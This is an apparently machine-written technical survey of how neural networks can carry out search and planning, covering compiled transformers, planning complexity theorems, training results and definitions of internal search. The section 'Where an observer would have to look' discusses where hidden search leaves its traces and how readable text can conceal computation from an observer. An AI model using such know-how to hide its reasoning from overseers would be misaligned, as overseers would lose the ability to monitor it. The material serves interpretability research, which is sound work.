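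Ma and Sojoudi tested the network on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs with 16 vertices. It got most situations right early in training, but took about 500 times as long to learn the last ones, in which the current vertex also had an edge back to the one before it. Gradient descent can therefore find the depth-first rule from one small graph, but the researchers had supplied half the mechanism. The result is also limited to graphs of the same size, because the trained matrices have one row per vertex. They leave training both layers together to future work.

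### Reusing the same layers

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, feeding the block's output back in as its input. With the step-by-step recursion, the block runs once per move. Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling network is also looped. Its two middle layers run about log₂ *n* times, and the same weights work for a map of any size.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a looped transformer with enough blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in the class NC, if the number of repetitions can grow as any fixed power of log *n*. NC contains the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) confirms that looping adds no power beyond the extra depth, since repeating a block *r* times corresponds to a circuit about *r* times as deep. Most researchers believe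 that some problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside NC, and for those the number of repetitions would have to grow faster than any fixed power of log *n*.

### A backtracking search written out in tokens

Chain of thought carries results from the last layer back to the first as text. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a few steps don't help much, because a transformer that writes only about log *n* tokens stays within TC⁰. But with enough tokens, a fixed number of layers can carry out a search of any length.

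In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) built such a network for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must be met. Their network follows DPLL, a classical procedure that assumes a value for a variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it meets a contradiction.

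In outline, a search over the clauses (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) and (a ∨ b ∨ c) could run as follows.

| Output | What the forward pass finds |
|---|---|
| a | Nothing follows yet, so assume that a is true |
| b | Still nothing follows, so assume that b is true |
| c | In the first clause, only c can still be true |
| backtrack | In the second clause, nothing can be true any more |
| a | This assumption still stands |
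| not b | Assuming b led to the contradiction |
| satisfiable | Every clause now contains something true |

The network writes *a* again after backtracking because it works out the current assignment by adding up the tokens since the last backtrack. It checks all clauses in parallel, using one vector multiplication per clause to count the conditions that are not yet false. A count of 0 means a contradiction, and a count of 1 means the remaining condition must hold.

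The construction has seven layers with five attention heads each for any number of variables *p*, though its vectors get longer as *p* grows. It holds only one assignment at a time, so it needs more steps than the compiled backward search, which holds all its alternatives at once. The upper bound is *p* · 2^(*p*+1) tokens, about 42 million for 20 variables.

Pan and colleagues also wrote a program that turns the construction into a set of weights. They tested the result on 102,000 random formulas with 4 to 20 variables, and every answer was right. No search exceeded 8*p* · 2^(0.08*p*) tokens, which is about 485 for 20 variables, because working out consequences removes most alternatives.

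They also trained ordinary transformers on written traces of this kind. On formulas with as many variables as in training, the networks gave the right answer in more than 99% of cases, and between 86% and 99% of the traces were correct at every step. Accuracy dropped sharply on formulas with more variables. The compiled network's weights also work only for formulas with at most 20 variables. A correct trace on small formulas therefore doesn't show that a network has a procedure for formulas of any size.

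### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

When a network writes out each move, it commits to one branch at a time. In a continuous chain of thought, the network feeds its last internal vector back as the next input instead of choosing a word. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer can search all branches at once this way.

In their construction, each place has its own direction in the vector, and a thought is a mixture of the directions of all the places reached so far. The network attends to every edge that starts at one of these places and adds the places where the edges end. After *D* thoughts it has reached every place within *D* moves of the start. This is the step-by-step recursion run forwards, with the *n* marks in one vector. It doesn't use doubling, so the path with 50 moves takes 50 thoughts.

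Zhu and colleagues compare this with written steps, for which the best earlier result for a transformer of fixed depth was an upper bound of O(*n*²). Ma and Sojoudi's depth-first search seems to improve on that bound. It enters each vertex once and leaves it at most once, so it needs at most about 2*n* moves. The advantage of continuous thoughts is therefore largest in graphs that branch a lot, where *D* is much smaller than *n*, and there is no advantage on 51 places in a row.

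Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts, and it did better than a 12-layer one that wrote out its steps. Its vectors came to encode several branches at once, although the training examples showed only the best path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training produces this encoding, using the same kind of problem, with a start and two possible destinations, exactly one of which can be reached from the start.

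### Where an observer would have to look

The same search can leave its intermediate results in very different places.

| How the network searches | Where the intermediate results are |
|---|---|
| One move per layer | In the features of single places; each layer adds the places one move further out |
| Doubling | In the features of pairs; successive layers hold distances of up to 2, 4, 8 moves |
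| Reused layers | In the same features after each repetition |
| Written chain of thought | In the text, except for what the network works out within one forward pass |
| Continuous chain of thought | In the vector that the network feeds back |

An observer who expects one move per layer could miss a doubling search, because no layer moves a subgoal one place closer to the robot. If the network reuses layers, the observer has to compare the same layer over successive repetitions.

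Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose measuring how much serial computation a model can do without producing anything a person can read. They define its "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest chain of basic operations between two readable points. For the Gemma 3 language models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Each operation is something like an addition or multiplication, so one step of a search would take many of them.

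If the tokens are readable, a transformer's opaque depth grows in proportion to its number of layers and only slightly with the length of the text. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from one token to the next, opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) refines the measure by making natural-language text the dividing point.

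Whether intermediate states count as readable can therefore matter more than the architecture. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises a passage of text over many passes. Its bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if nobody can read what it carries from one pass to the next, and 1.1 times if someone can. Continuous thoughts raise the same question. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, an observer can tell which places the search has reached by comparing the vector with the direction for each place, but only if they already know those directions.

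Readable text doesn't rule out a hidden search either. Like the two-layer network, Ma and Sojoudi's six-layer network writes a valid depth-first trace. But if the graph has no cycles and the target is within nine moves of the start, the six-layer network never enters a dead end, so its trace reaches the target without backtracking and shows no sign of the alternatives. The network compares the branches before it writes each word, in the lists stored at the edge tokens.

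## Planning problems that have no small policy

Extra layers, written steps and fed-back vectors all let a network search for longer, but some planning problems may be too hard for any policy that is both small and fast. The usual argument for this starts from a theorem about how hard it is, in general, to determine whether a plan exists. The theorem doesn't prove this by itself, because a policy only has to choose the next action.

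### How hard it is to tell whether a plan exists

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it runs. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it by a polynomial-time program. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete.

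Some plans are too long to write down in that much memory. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) gives the example of a binary counter, written in a version of STRIPS where an action can also require an atom to be false. Each atom is a digit, with true for 1 and false for 0. An action changes one digit to 1 and all lower digits to 0, and is possible only when that digit is 0 and all the lower ones are 1. Counting from 000 to 111 takes seven actions, and counting from all 0s to all 1s with 50 digits takes about 1.1 quadrillion.

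Bylander's program decides whether a plan exists without storing a whole plan. Like the doubling method for path-finding, it splits a long plan at a midpoint into two halves. But it tries one midpoint at a time and recomputes answers as needed instead of storing one for every pair of states, so it only has to store one midpoint per level of halving. With *N* atoms, *N* levels are enough, so the program uses little memory, but it takes far too long to be practical.

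For the other half of the proof, Bylander translates any computation with limited memory into a planning problem whose actions are the computer's steps. A plan exists exactly when the computation ends in "yes". The translation works even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects, but it needs delete effects, which make atoms false. Without them, an atom that becomes true stays true, so a shortest plan can't have more actions than there are atoms, and the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

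Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. Mao and colleagues cite his result to suggest that no fixed-size transformer is likely to solve Sokoban in general.

### The quick argument and its gap

Spelled out, the argument from PSPACE-completeness to the absence of small policies goes like this:

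1. Suppose a PSPACE-complete family of planning problems has a policy of polynomial size that takes polynomial time per action and reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable.
2. To find out whether a problem has a plan, run the policy from the initial state and see whether it reaches the goal.
3. Each action takes polynomial time, so the whole run does too.
4. The family therefore has a polynomial-time decision procedure, which contradicts what most researchers believe.

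Step 3 is wrong. On the binary counter, the policy "make the lowest false digit true and clear the digits below it" is tiny and never makes a mistake, but with 50 digits its run takes 1.1 quadrillion actions. Such a long run doesn't conflict with PSPACE-completeness, because following a policy only requires remembering the current state and the number of actions so far, and PSPACE puts no limit on time.

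Bäckström and Jonsson show that a family of planning problems can have a small policy even when deciding which of them are solvable is PSPACE-complete. Their example uses Bylander's translation of deterministic computations into planning problems, which allows at most one action in any reachable state. Taking that action is a perfect policy for every solvable problem in the family, and it gives shortest plans. Culberson's proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete therefore doesn't by itself rule out a small policy for Sokoban.

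### The debate over universal plans

Planning researchers argued about the size of policies long before they trained neural networks as planners. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots in unpredictable surroundings use "universal plans", which assign an action to every possible state in advance. In current terms, a universal plan is a policy for one fixed goal.

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that the table of states and actions must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, so an agent has to do some reasoning before it acts. He supported this with a counting argument. With 30 atoms there are about a billion sets of atoms, and even with two actions, there are 2 to the power of a billion ways to assign an action to each set. There are far too few short descriptions to cover all of these assignments, so almost every one needs about a billion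 bits to describe.

Schoppers replied that planning problems have structure, which a small universal plan can exploit. Counting doesn't answer this, because it concerns the typical assignment and a robot needs only one that works. Bäckström and Jonsson's variant of the binary counter illustrates the difference. It adds an atom that every action can make either true or false. With three digits there are 128 shortest plans, and with *n* digits there are 2^(2^*n* − 1). As *n* grows, the share of these plans that have a description of polynomial length shrinks to zero. Yet the plan that always makes the extra atom false is as easy to describe as the plan for the original counter.

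In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), David Chapman answered Ginsberg with Blockhead, a working program that efficiently solved the "fruitcake problem", an example that Ginsberg had called infeasible for universal plans. This refuted Ginsberg's example but not his general claim. Jonsson and Bäckström write in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that neither side of the debate had given a rigorous argument.

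Bart Selman proved in 1994 that for some goals in Blocks World, no policy that must follow shortest plans is both small and fast unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of problem classes that starts with P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) and NP and lies within PSPACE. It collapses if the classes above some level contain no new problems, which most researchers think is false.

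### The theorem that closes the gap

Jonsson and Bäckström dropped the requirement that plans be shortest. They proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some planning problems have no policy of polynomial size and polynomial running time per action that reaches the goal from every state from which it can be reached. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) gives a revised proof.

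The proof avoids the gap by using problems whose plans are all short. It turns 3-SAT, the problem of making every clause of a formula true, into a planning problem. One kind of action sets a variable to true or false, and no action can change it afterwards. Another kind marks a clause as satisfied once one of its conditions holds. The goal is to mark every clause.

In the three-clause formula used earlier to illustrate backtracking, setting both a and b to true leads to a contradiction. A policy can safely set a to true first, but if it then sets b to true, it can no longer reach the goal. A policy that never fails must detect this before it assigns b, and for large formulas that requires solving the hard part of 3-SAT.

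A formula with *n* variables has at most 8*n*³ different clauses. Each atom becomes true at most once, so no plan has more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* actions, which is 64,040 for 20 variables. Running a small, fast policy for that many actions would decide in polynomial time whether the formula can be satisfied.

A single polynomial-time policy that solved these problems for every *n* would prove P = NP. A relational network is such a policy if it uses the same weights for any number of objects and its number of rounds grows only polynomially. The theorem also covers a separate policy for each *n*, however it was found, so it needs the stronger assumption that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

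Both limits, on size and on time, are necessary. Without the limit on size, a policy can store the right action for every state in an exponentially large table and look it up quickly. Without the limit on time, a small program can search for a shortest plan before every action and carry out only the first step. The theorem also doesn't apply to a language model that can write out a search of any length before it acts.

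Bäckström and Jonsson built planning problems that always have a solution and in which the first action of any valid plan shows whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. If the plan starts with "satisfiable", it continues by setting the variables and checking the clauses. If it starts with "unsatisfiable", it has to go through every assignment and identify a false clause in each, which takes exponentially many actions. However long the plan is, its first action is enough to give the answer. So if one algorithm could produce the next action of some plan for every solvable STRIPS problem in polynomial time, P would equal NP.

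They also proved a limit on how much advice about a domain can help. Suppose someone spends unlimited time studying a domain's actions and writes down a polynomial amount of helpful information, such as subgoal orderings or ready-made sequences of actions. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time program can use that information to decide, for every initial state and goal, whether a plan exists. Particular domains may still have small, fast rule selectors, but no general method can supply one for every domain. The theorem doesn't directly cover hints about a single problem, such as which blocks are above A in a given tower.

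### Why Sokoban resists serialization

In Sokoban, a worker can push one box at a time and cannot pull. In the following puzzle, @ is the worker, # is a wall, and the goal is to push box R onto square g.

```
########
#####.##
#####.##
#.R.PQg#
#..@...#
########
```

R can reach g only along its own row, so P and Q have to leave that row, and their only way out is the shaft above Q. The solution is to push Q up two squares, push P right one square and up one, and then push R right four squares.

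A serialized search can't find this. To get to g, R must first stand on the square where Q is now. The push that puts it there requires R to be on P's present square and Q's present square to be empty. (It also requires the worker to be behind R, which is easy to arrange last.)

If the search starts by getting R onto P's square, the shortest way is to push Q up one square, P right one and R right two. P is then stuck, with Q above it and R on its left, because the worker can't pull, and no box can ever move again. If the search starts by emptying Q's square, one push is enough, and the search then keeps that square empty. But P has to pass through that square to leave the row, so R can't get past P.

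In Sokoban, a box moved out of the way still takes up space in the maze, whereas in Blocks World any block in the way can go on the table. Q has to move further than it would just to get out of the way, because P needs the space where Q would otherwise stop. If the shaft were above P instead, P would have to move first.

For rows with a single shaft, one could still write a simple rule that moves the box under the shaft first, as far up as it can go. A larger maze can have many shafts and passages, and clearing one may block another. Mao and colleagues list Sokoban as not serializable in their table of six domains, but they don't prove that no simple rule can order the boxes in every maze. Applying Jonsson and Bäckström's argument to Sokoban would require puzzles that encode a hard problem and also have short solutions. Sokoban's PSPACE-completeness doesn't guarantee that such puzzles have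 short solutions.

### Other domains with limited space

Mao and colleagues' warning about limited space and carrying capacity applies even to a small delivery problem. Suppose two trucks can each carry nine tonnes and make only one trip, and four packages weigh 6, 5, 4 and 3 tonnes. The only solution is to pair 6 with 3 and 5 with 4. A policy that puts the 5-tonne and 3-tonne packages together stays within the first truck's limit, but the other two packages weigh ten tonnes, which is too much for the second truck.

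With many trucks and packages, this becomes the bin-packing problem, which is NP-complete. A plan needs only a few actions per package, so a single fast policy that always found a way to deliver everything would also solve bin packing in polynomial time.

### What small policies can still do

The impossibility theorems concern policies that succeed on every solvable problem as the problems grow without limit. They don't show how common the hard problems are. Bylander accepts methods that solve most problems efficiently and fail on the rest, and excludes them only because he is studying guarantees.

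Some whole domains also have small policies. Jonsson and Bäckström point out that whenever a program can find shortest plans in polynomial time, running it before each action and taking the first action of the plan gives a small, fast policy. This may not work if the plans aren't the shortest. For example, if a planner always flips an irrelevant switch before turning on a lamp, a policy that takes only the first action of each new plan will flip the switch forever. Their paper leaves open whether a small, fast policy exists for every domain where *some* plan is easy to find.

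The theorems also don't apply to problems of bounded size, because a finite table can cover every case. They are therefore consistent with the 3-SAT transformer that Pan and colleagues compiled, which answered correctly on every test formula with up to 20 variables, and with some trained networks, which solve most Sokoban puzzles on a small board.

Another possibility is a policy that is sometimes wrong. Ginsberg noted that several researchers in the universal-plans debate, including Agre and Chapman, expected only an approximation to a universal plan. How serious a mistake is depends on whether the policy can undo it. In the Sokoban puzzle, pushing P under Q and then R up against P makes the puzzle unsolvable, while in Blocks World every action has another that reverses it.

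For domains where every action is reversible, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström propose a policy that picks a random next state. Deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete in such domains, but if the goal is reachable, the random policy eventually reaches it. The average number of actions it needs is at most the number of states times the number of direct connections between them. A blocks-world problem with four blocks has 125 states and 136 connections, so the bound is 17,000 actions. With ten blocks, the bound is about 18 quadrillion.

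## What training finds

Three separate claims bear on whether training produces anything like the compiled networks. A method is *representable* if some setting of a network's weights carries it out. It is *learnable* if a particular training procedure, with particular data, reaches such a setting. The trained network *generalizes* if it also works on problems larger than those in the training data. A network can also solve every problem of the size it trained on by some other method, which might not work on larger ones.

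### More objects and more layers

Mao and colleagues tested their predictions about network size on Neural Logic Machines of breadth 2. They trained the networks by trial and error, without example solutions, on problems with about 10 objects, then evaluated them on problems with 10, 30 and 50. In the table, *n* is the number of objects, and each result is an average over three training runs.

| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
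|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, success rate | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Assembly3, success rate | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logistics, success rate | 3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Logistics, success rate | *n*/5 + 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clearing a block, plan length | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Clearing a block, plan length | *n*/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

In Assembly3, every object belongs to category A, B or C. The policy must pick one of each, in that order, so that the A matches the B and the B matches the C. Only one such triple exists. To pick the right A, the network has to compute whether some B that matches it also matches a C, which takes two nested quantifiers. One layer can compute whether an A has a matching B, but not whether that B has a matching C, so no amount of training could make a one-layer network reliable. With two layers, training found weights that work as well on 50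 objects as on 10.

This version of Logistics has only trucks and cities, and some roads are one-way, so the task is to find a path. The three-layer network solved every problem with 10 cities but failed on most of the larger ones, where the destination can be more than three links away. The other network also has three layers for 10 cities, but it applies the same layer 7 times for 30 cities and 11 times for 50. Mao and colleagues chose these depths to exceed the largest distance on the map. Their description of the maps doesn't quite fit this, because attaching each new city to a leaf of the tree would produce one long chain, with 49 links for 50 cities. The actual maps must have had more branches.

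Every network cleared the target block every time, but random moves would eventually do that too. Plan length is more informative, but even with 50 blocks the better network needed only 3.5 actions on average. This suggests that the target usually had few blocks above it, and that larger problems added many blocks without making the towers much taller. Mao and colleagues don't report the shortest possible plan lengths, so it is unclear how close 3.5 is to the minimum.

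These experiments support the predictions about depth, but they don't show which algorithm the networks learned. Any method for Assembly3 has to combine the two matches. In Logistics, a network could spread information from the destination or from the truck and would need the same number of layers either way. Mao and colleagues measured only success rates and plan lengths, not what the layers computed.

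### When a learned policy fails

Earlier networks had generalized as far as Mao and colleagues' did. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026) credits Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020) with Blocks World policies that scaled to problems orders of magnitude larger than those in training. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) reports that graph neural networks have since become a standard choice for learning policies that must work across a whole domain.

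Results vary a lot between domains. *Exploring the Limits of Relational Graph Neural Networks in PushWorld* (Stante, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, summarizes tests of a reinforcement-learning method by Ståhlberg and colleagues. The learned policies solved every test problem in six of ten domains, roughly 70–80% in three others, and 36% in the last, which required a feature that two-variable logic can't express. When Ståhlberg and colleagues supplied that feature as an extra atom, the success rate rose to 91%, so most of the failures in that domain came from limits on what the network could represent.

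The cause is often harder to find. Stante used the same method on a simplified version of PushWorld, a box-pushing puzzle similar to Sokoban, and sketched a proof that deciding whether its puzzles are solvable is NP-hard. The policies cleared some paths blocked by boxes, but they followed no consistent system and seemed to succeed by chance. Stante also gave the training program a check that recognizes some dead ends. Policies trained with it didn't reliably avoid those dead ends, and they did worse in other tests, wandering aimlessly or pushing boxes at random even on small grids. He could not determine whether the network lacked expressive power or had failed to learn something it could represent.

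### A network with two methods available

Ye and colleagues studied a task that can test both explanations. Given an undirected graph, a transformer has to predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes. Two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs got every pair right on almost all new random graphs. But they did so on almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, or of two separate ten-node groups in which all nodes are linked to each other. Adding layers and trying many training settings didn't help.

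Ye and colleagues show that two layers are enough for these graphs, using a simplified transformer that appends each layer's output to its stored values instead of adding it. Each attention step multiplies three copies of the stored values. If those values cover paths of up to *d* links, their product joins three such paths and covers up to 3*d*. One layer handles distances of up to 3, and two layers handle distances of up to 9, which is the distance between the ends of a ten-node chain. They also prove that networks without negative weights cannot exceed this limit, since every such network with *L* layers makes a mistake on at least one graph with a largest distance of 3^*L* + 1.

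The network can also use a much simpler rule and predict that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. This works well on random graphs, where such nodes usually belong to the same large component. It fails on the two groups of ten, where every node has nine neighbours but no link joins the groups.

Ye and colleagues prove that if a network's layers treat all node labels alike, its weights split into two parts. One part combines information along links and can carry out the path-joining method. The other ignores the links between particular nodes and computes with the number of neighbours each node has. Early in training, both parts grow because both give the right answer on easy pairs. After that, the result depends on the training graphs:

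- Disconnected graphs weaken the neighbour-counting part, because it wrongly predicts connections between separate components.
- Connected graphs with distances above 3^*L* strengthen it, because the path-joining part cannot cover those distances and counting neighbours is the only way left to reduce the error.

The remedy is to remove training graphs that are too hard for the network. When Ye and colleagues did this with a one-layer network, almost all of its weight ended up in the path-joining part. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with distances of up to 9 also generalized to the chains and the fully linked groups. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm. Training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer network that never trained on distances of 3 learned the method for the shortest chains but failed on slightly longer ones.

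In the simplified network, the weights show which method training found. For ordinary transformers, behaviour on unusual graphs rules out neighbour counting but doesn't identify the method in the same detail. The proof about training also assumes non-negative weights, symmetry between labels, and a special error function. The experiments didn't enforce non-negative weights, but the limit of 3^*L* still predicted the results well. Networks with two and three layers were more than 99% accurate on pairs within the limit and unreliable beyond it.

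### Learning to write a path backwards

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about training, but for an easier kind of path-finding. Its single-layer transformer receives the links of a tree, the root, and a goal node at the end of a branch, and writes out its steps.

Suppose node 1 is the root and has children 2 and 3, node 2 has children 4 and 5, and the goal is 5. The path from the goal to the root is easy to find because every node has only one parent, so the network must go from 5 to 2 and then to 1. Starting from the root is harder, because both 2 and 3 are possible next steps. The network therefore first writes the path backwards, as 5, 2, 1, and then reverses it.

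The goal-to-root task takes one attention head. Each link is a single token that contains the parent and the child. The head finds the link whose child is the current node and outputs it, and that link's parent becomes the next current node. The root-to-goal task takes two heads. One finds the next link, and the other keeps a marker for the direction and switches it when the path reaches the root. A path of *m* links then takes 2*m* steps.

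Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds these mechanisms when all trainable weights start at zero. The training trees are perfect binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. The training error shrinks towards zero for both tasks. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of training steps roughly proportional to 1/ε for the goal-to-root task, and at most about 1/ε^(3/2) for the root-to-goal task.

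The learned rule also works on other trees and longer paths. For the goal-to-root task, suppose the training trees have 31 nodes and paths of four links, and the test tree is a single chain of 31 nodes. By the paper's error formula, once the training error is small enough, the error on this chain is at most about 99 times as large, and more training can make the chain error arbitrarily small. In the paper's experiments, the error also approached zero on 1,024 random trees of different shapes. But the test trees can only use node labels from the training set, so a network with 31 labels is never tested on a tree with 32 nodes.

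As in Ma and Sojoudi's theorem about depth-first search, the researchers fixed part of the network and trained only the matrices that direct attention. They also used training examples that show the method. For the root-to-goal task, the examples include the backward path and the direction marker at every step. Their theorem shows that training on such examples can produce a general rule, but not that a network would discover the backward path from examples that contain only the finished path from root to goal.

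### Learning to check a plan

Checking whether a given plan works is easier than finding one, but it requires the network to track how each action changes the state. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines when a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check long ones.

The main positive result covers "well-formed" domains, in which an action never adds an atom that is already true or deletes one that is already false. The Blocks World actions used here satisfy this condition. In such a domain, the network can determine whether any atom is true by counting, without finding the last action that affected it. In the tower example, handsfree is true at the start, which counts as 1. Lifting a block subtracts 1 and putting it down adds 1. After unstack(D, C), place-table(D) and unstack(C, B), the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the hand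 is full.

Counting additions and removals fails if actions can have no effect. Suppose a plan adds a red ball to a bag, adds red again although it is already there, and then removes red. The count is 1, but the bag contains no red ball. The network has to find the last action that added or removed red, which may be arbitrarily far back. Effects that depend on the current state can be harder still. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, so a light's final state depends on whether the number of presses affecting it is odd or even.

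Sarrof and colleagues connect these cases to learning through C-RASP, a small programming language that works mainly by counting earlier positions that satisfy a condition. Under an earlier theorem, transformers can learn a task from short inputs and generalize to longer ones if a C-RASP program can solve it. The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary, but larger planning problems have more objects to name. Their extension, C\*-RASP, can also check whether the object names at two positions match, whatever the names are. They prove that a C\*-RASP program can check plans in every well-formed domain and in every domain whose actions delete nothing. For some other STRIPS domains and some domains with state-dependent effects, no such program exists.

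The theory uses an idealized model of training, which selects the simplest transformer that gives the right answer on every input up to half the target length. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that transformer, so Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200.

| Domain | Version | Result on longer plans |
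|---|---|---|
| Heavy Grippers (a robot moves balls between rooms) | well-formed | high accuracy |
| Heavy Grippers | nothing is ever deleted | high accuracy, with a mild decline |
| Colors (coloured balls go into bags) | well-formed | high accuracy |
| Colors | actions may have no effect | accuracy falls as plans get longer |
| Lights Out | well-formed | perfect generalization |
| Lights Out | effects depend on the state | no better than chance |

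In Colors and Heavy Grippers, the longer plans also involved more objects. Separate tests increased only the number of objects or only the plan length, and the well-formed versions still performed well in both.

The Lights Out results show how much the description of a problem matters. On a 5 × 5 board, the state-dependent version has 25 actions, one per light. The well-formed version has 512, one for every combination of states that a pressed light and its neighbours can have. Each action's name then shows which of these lights were on, so whoever writes the plan has already done much of the work of tracking the board.

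Sarrof and colleagues cite a proof by Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) that a restricted kind of transformer can check any STRIPS plan if the set of objects is fixed, so these failures don't come from a general inability to represent plan checking. But the C-RASP theory predicts that ordinary training won't find a solution that works on longer plans, and the experimental results match this prediction. The problem doesn't arise in many planning domains. In the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, the problem generators for 70% of the domains can only produce well-formed problems.

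### Using the state or the history

A transformer that writes out its search can use its earlier steps, unlike the policies discussed so far, and training may make it depend on those steps even when they are irrelevant. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on 3-SAT with 50 variables.

The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on 5,000 complete solver records containing about 150,000 decisions. An ordinary program works out the consequences of each assignment and writes down the resulting state, including any contradiction. The transformer then either picks the next variable and value or backtracks. Whether it should backtrack depends only on the current state. The researchers then collected 28,420 pairs of situations with identical current states but different histories. On average, the transformer chose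 the same action in only 71% of the pairs.

Phua and colleagues corrected this with an attention mask that lets each decision use the original problem and the current state but blocks all earlier decisions. The network's choices then agreed on every pair, as the construction guarantees. The table shows how many test problems each network solved, first with the complete history in its input and then with only the problem and the current state.

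| Network and training data | Complete history | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, complete records | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Masked attention, complete records | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, 5,000 separate states | – | 69.3% |
| Ordinary attention, 100,000 separate states | – | 93.0% |
| Small feed-forward network, features of the state | – | 99.2% |

The last three rows show that the decision is easy to represent and to learn when the training examples contain only states. Training on complete records produced a predictor that stopped working without the history. The masked network can't read the earlier decisions, so its low score with the complete history has a different cause. As the record grows, the current state ends up at later positions than any in training.

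Milder remedies didn't work. Hiding random parts of the history during training, or limiting the network to the last three decisions, left it solving fewer than 4% of problems when the history was absent. When an added training objective rewarded equal answers for equal states, the network learned to continue at every contradiction, so its answers were consistent but useless.

The mask only helps if the current state contains everything the decision requires. In a separate test on depth-first tree traversal, the natural record spreads the list of visited children over many earlier steps. The trained networks made more mistakes as the number of children grew, roughly as if each child were another independent chance to fail. Listing the visited children at the current step solved the problem. Ma and Sojoudi's compiled two-layer network collects this information from the record without error,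 so the difficulty lies in learning to collect it rather than in representing the method.

Phua and colleagues found the same general pattern in graph colouring, Blocks World and parsing. In all three, the transformer only has to recognize a contradiction that the ordinary program has already exposed. Recognizing a dead end before any contradiction appears requires looking ahead, and their attempts to train a separate component for this did not help. A policy for problems with irreversible actions, such as the 3-SAT planning problems or Sokoban, needs this ability.

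## What would show that a network runs a search

A policy that avoids dead ends in Sokoban may look ahead, or it may have learned to recognize the positions that come just before them. To tell which, we need a definition of search that distinguishes the two and an experiment that would give different results for each.

### What counts as a search

Three systems are useful for testing definitions of search. A lookup table stores the right action for every state. A rule selector has only one rule for each subgoal, so it produces a chain of forced steps. Parallel reachability marks places outwards from the goal, one move further in each round, and the robot moves to the neighbouring place that was marked first.

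All three systems, including the table, can always choose actions that are the first steps of short plans, so defining search by this behaviour can't settle whether a network runs one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known structural definition, that of an "optimizer". An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the searching. The lookup table is similar, because whoever filled it in may have searched, but the table only stores the results.

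The chain of forced steps represents its goal explicitly but has only one candidate at each step, so it isn't an optimizer either. Parallel reachability is harder to classify. It never lists individual plans, because one mark stands for every path of a given length from a place to the goal. It doesn't compute a score for a path either, although the round in which a mark arrives serves as one. A strict reader could say it isn't an optimizer because it lacks an explicit objective, even though it does the same job as a program that tries paths one at a time.

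People disagree about how explicit a search has to be. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called his definition of an optimizer very mechanistic and mentioned Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as a rival approach. On Dennett's view, a system has goals if treating it as having them predicts its behavior well, so a good enough lookup table would qualify. Requiring an explicit objective might exclude people, since the brain probably has no part that stores an objective for the rest to maximize, though Hubinger and colleagues count people as optimizers. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

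For planning, a narrower definition is enough. A network plans if it represents more than one possible course of action, tests them against the goal, and makes a choice that depends on the results.

| | Lookup table | Chain of forced steps | Parallel reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can act like a planner | yes | yes | yes |
| Represents several possible futures | no | no, only one | yes, all at once |
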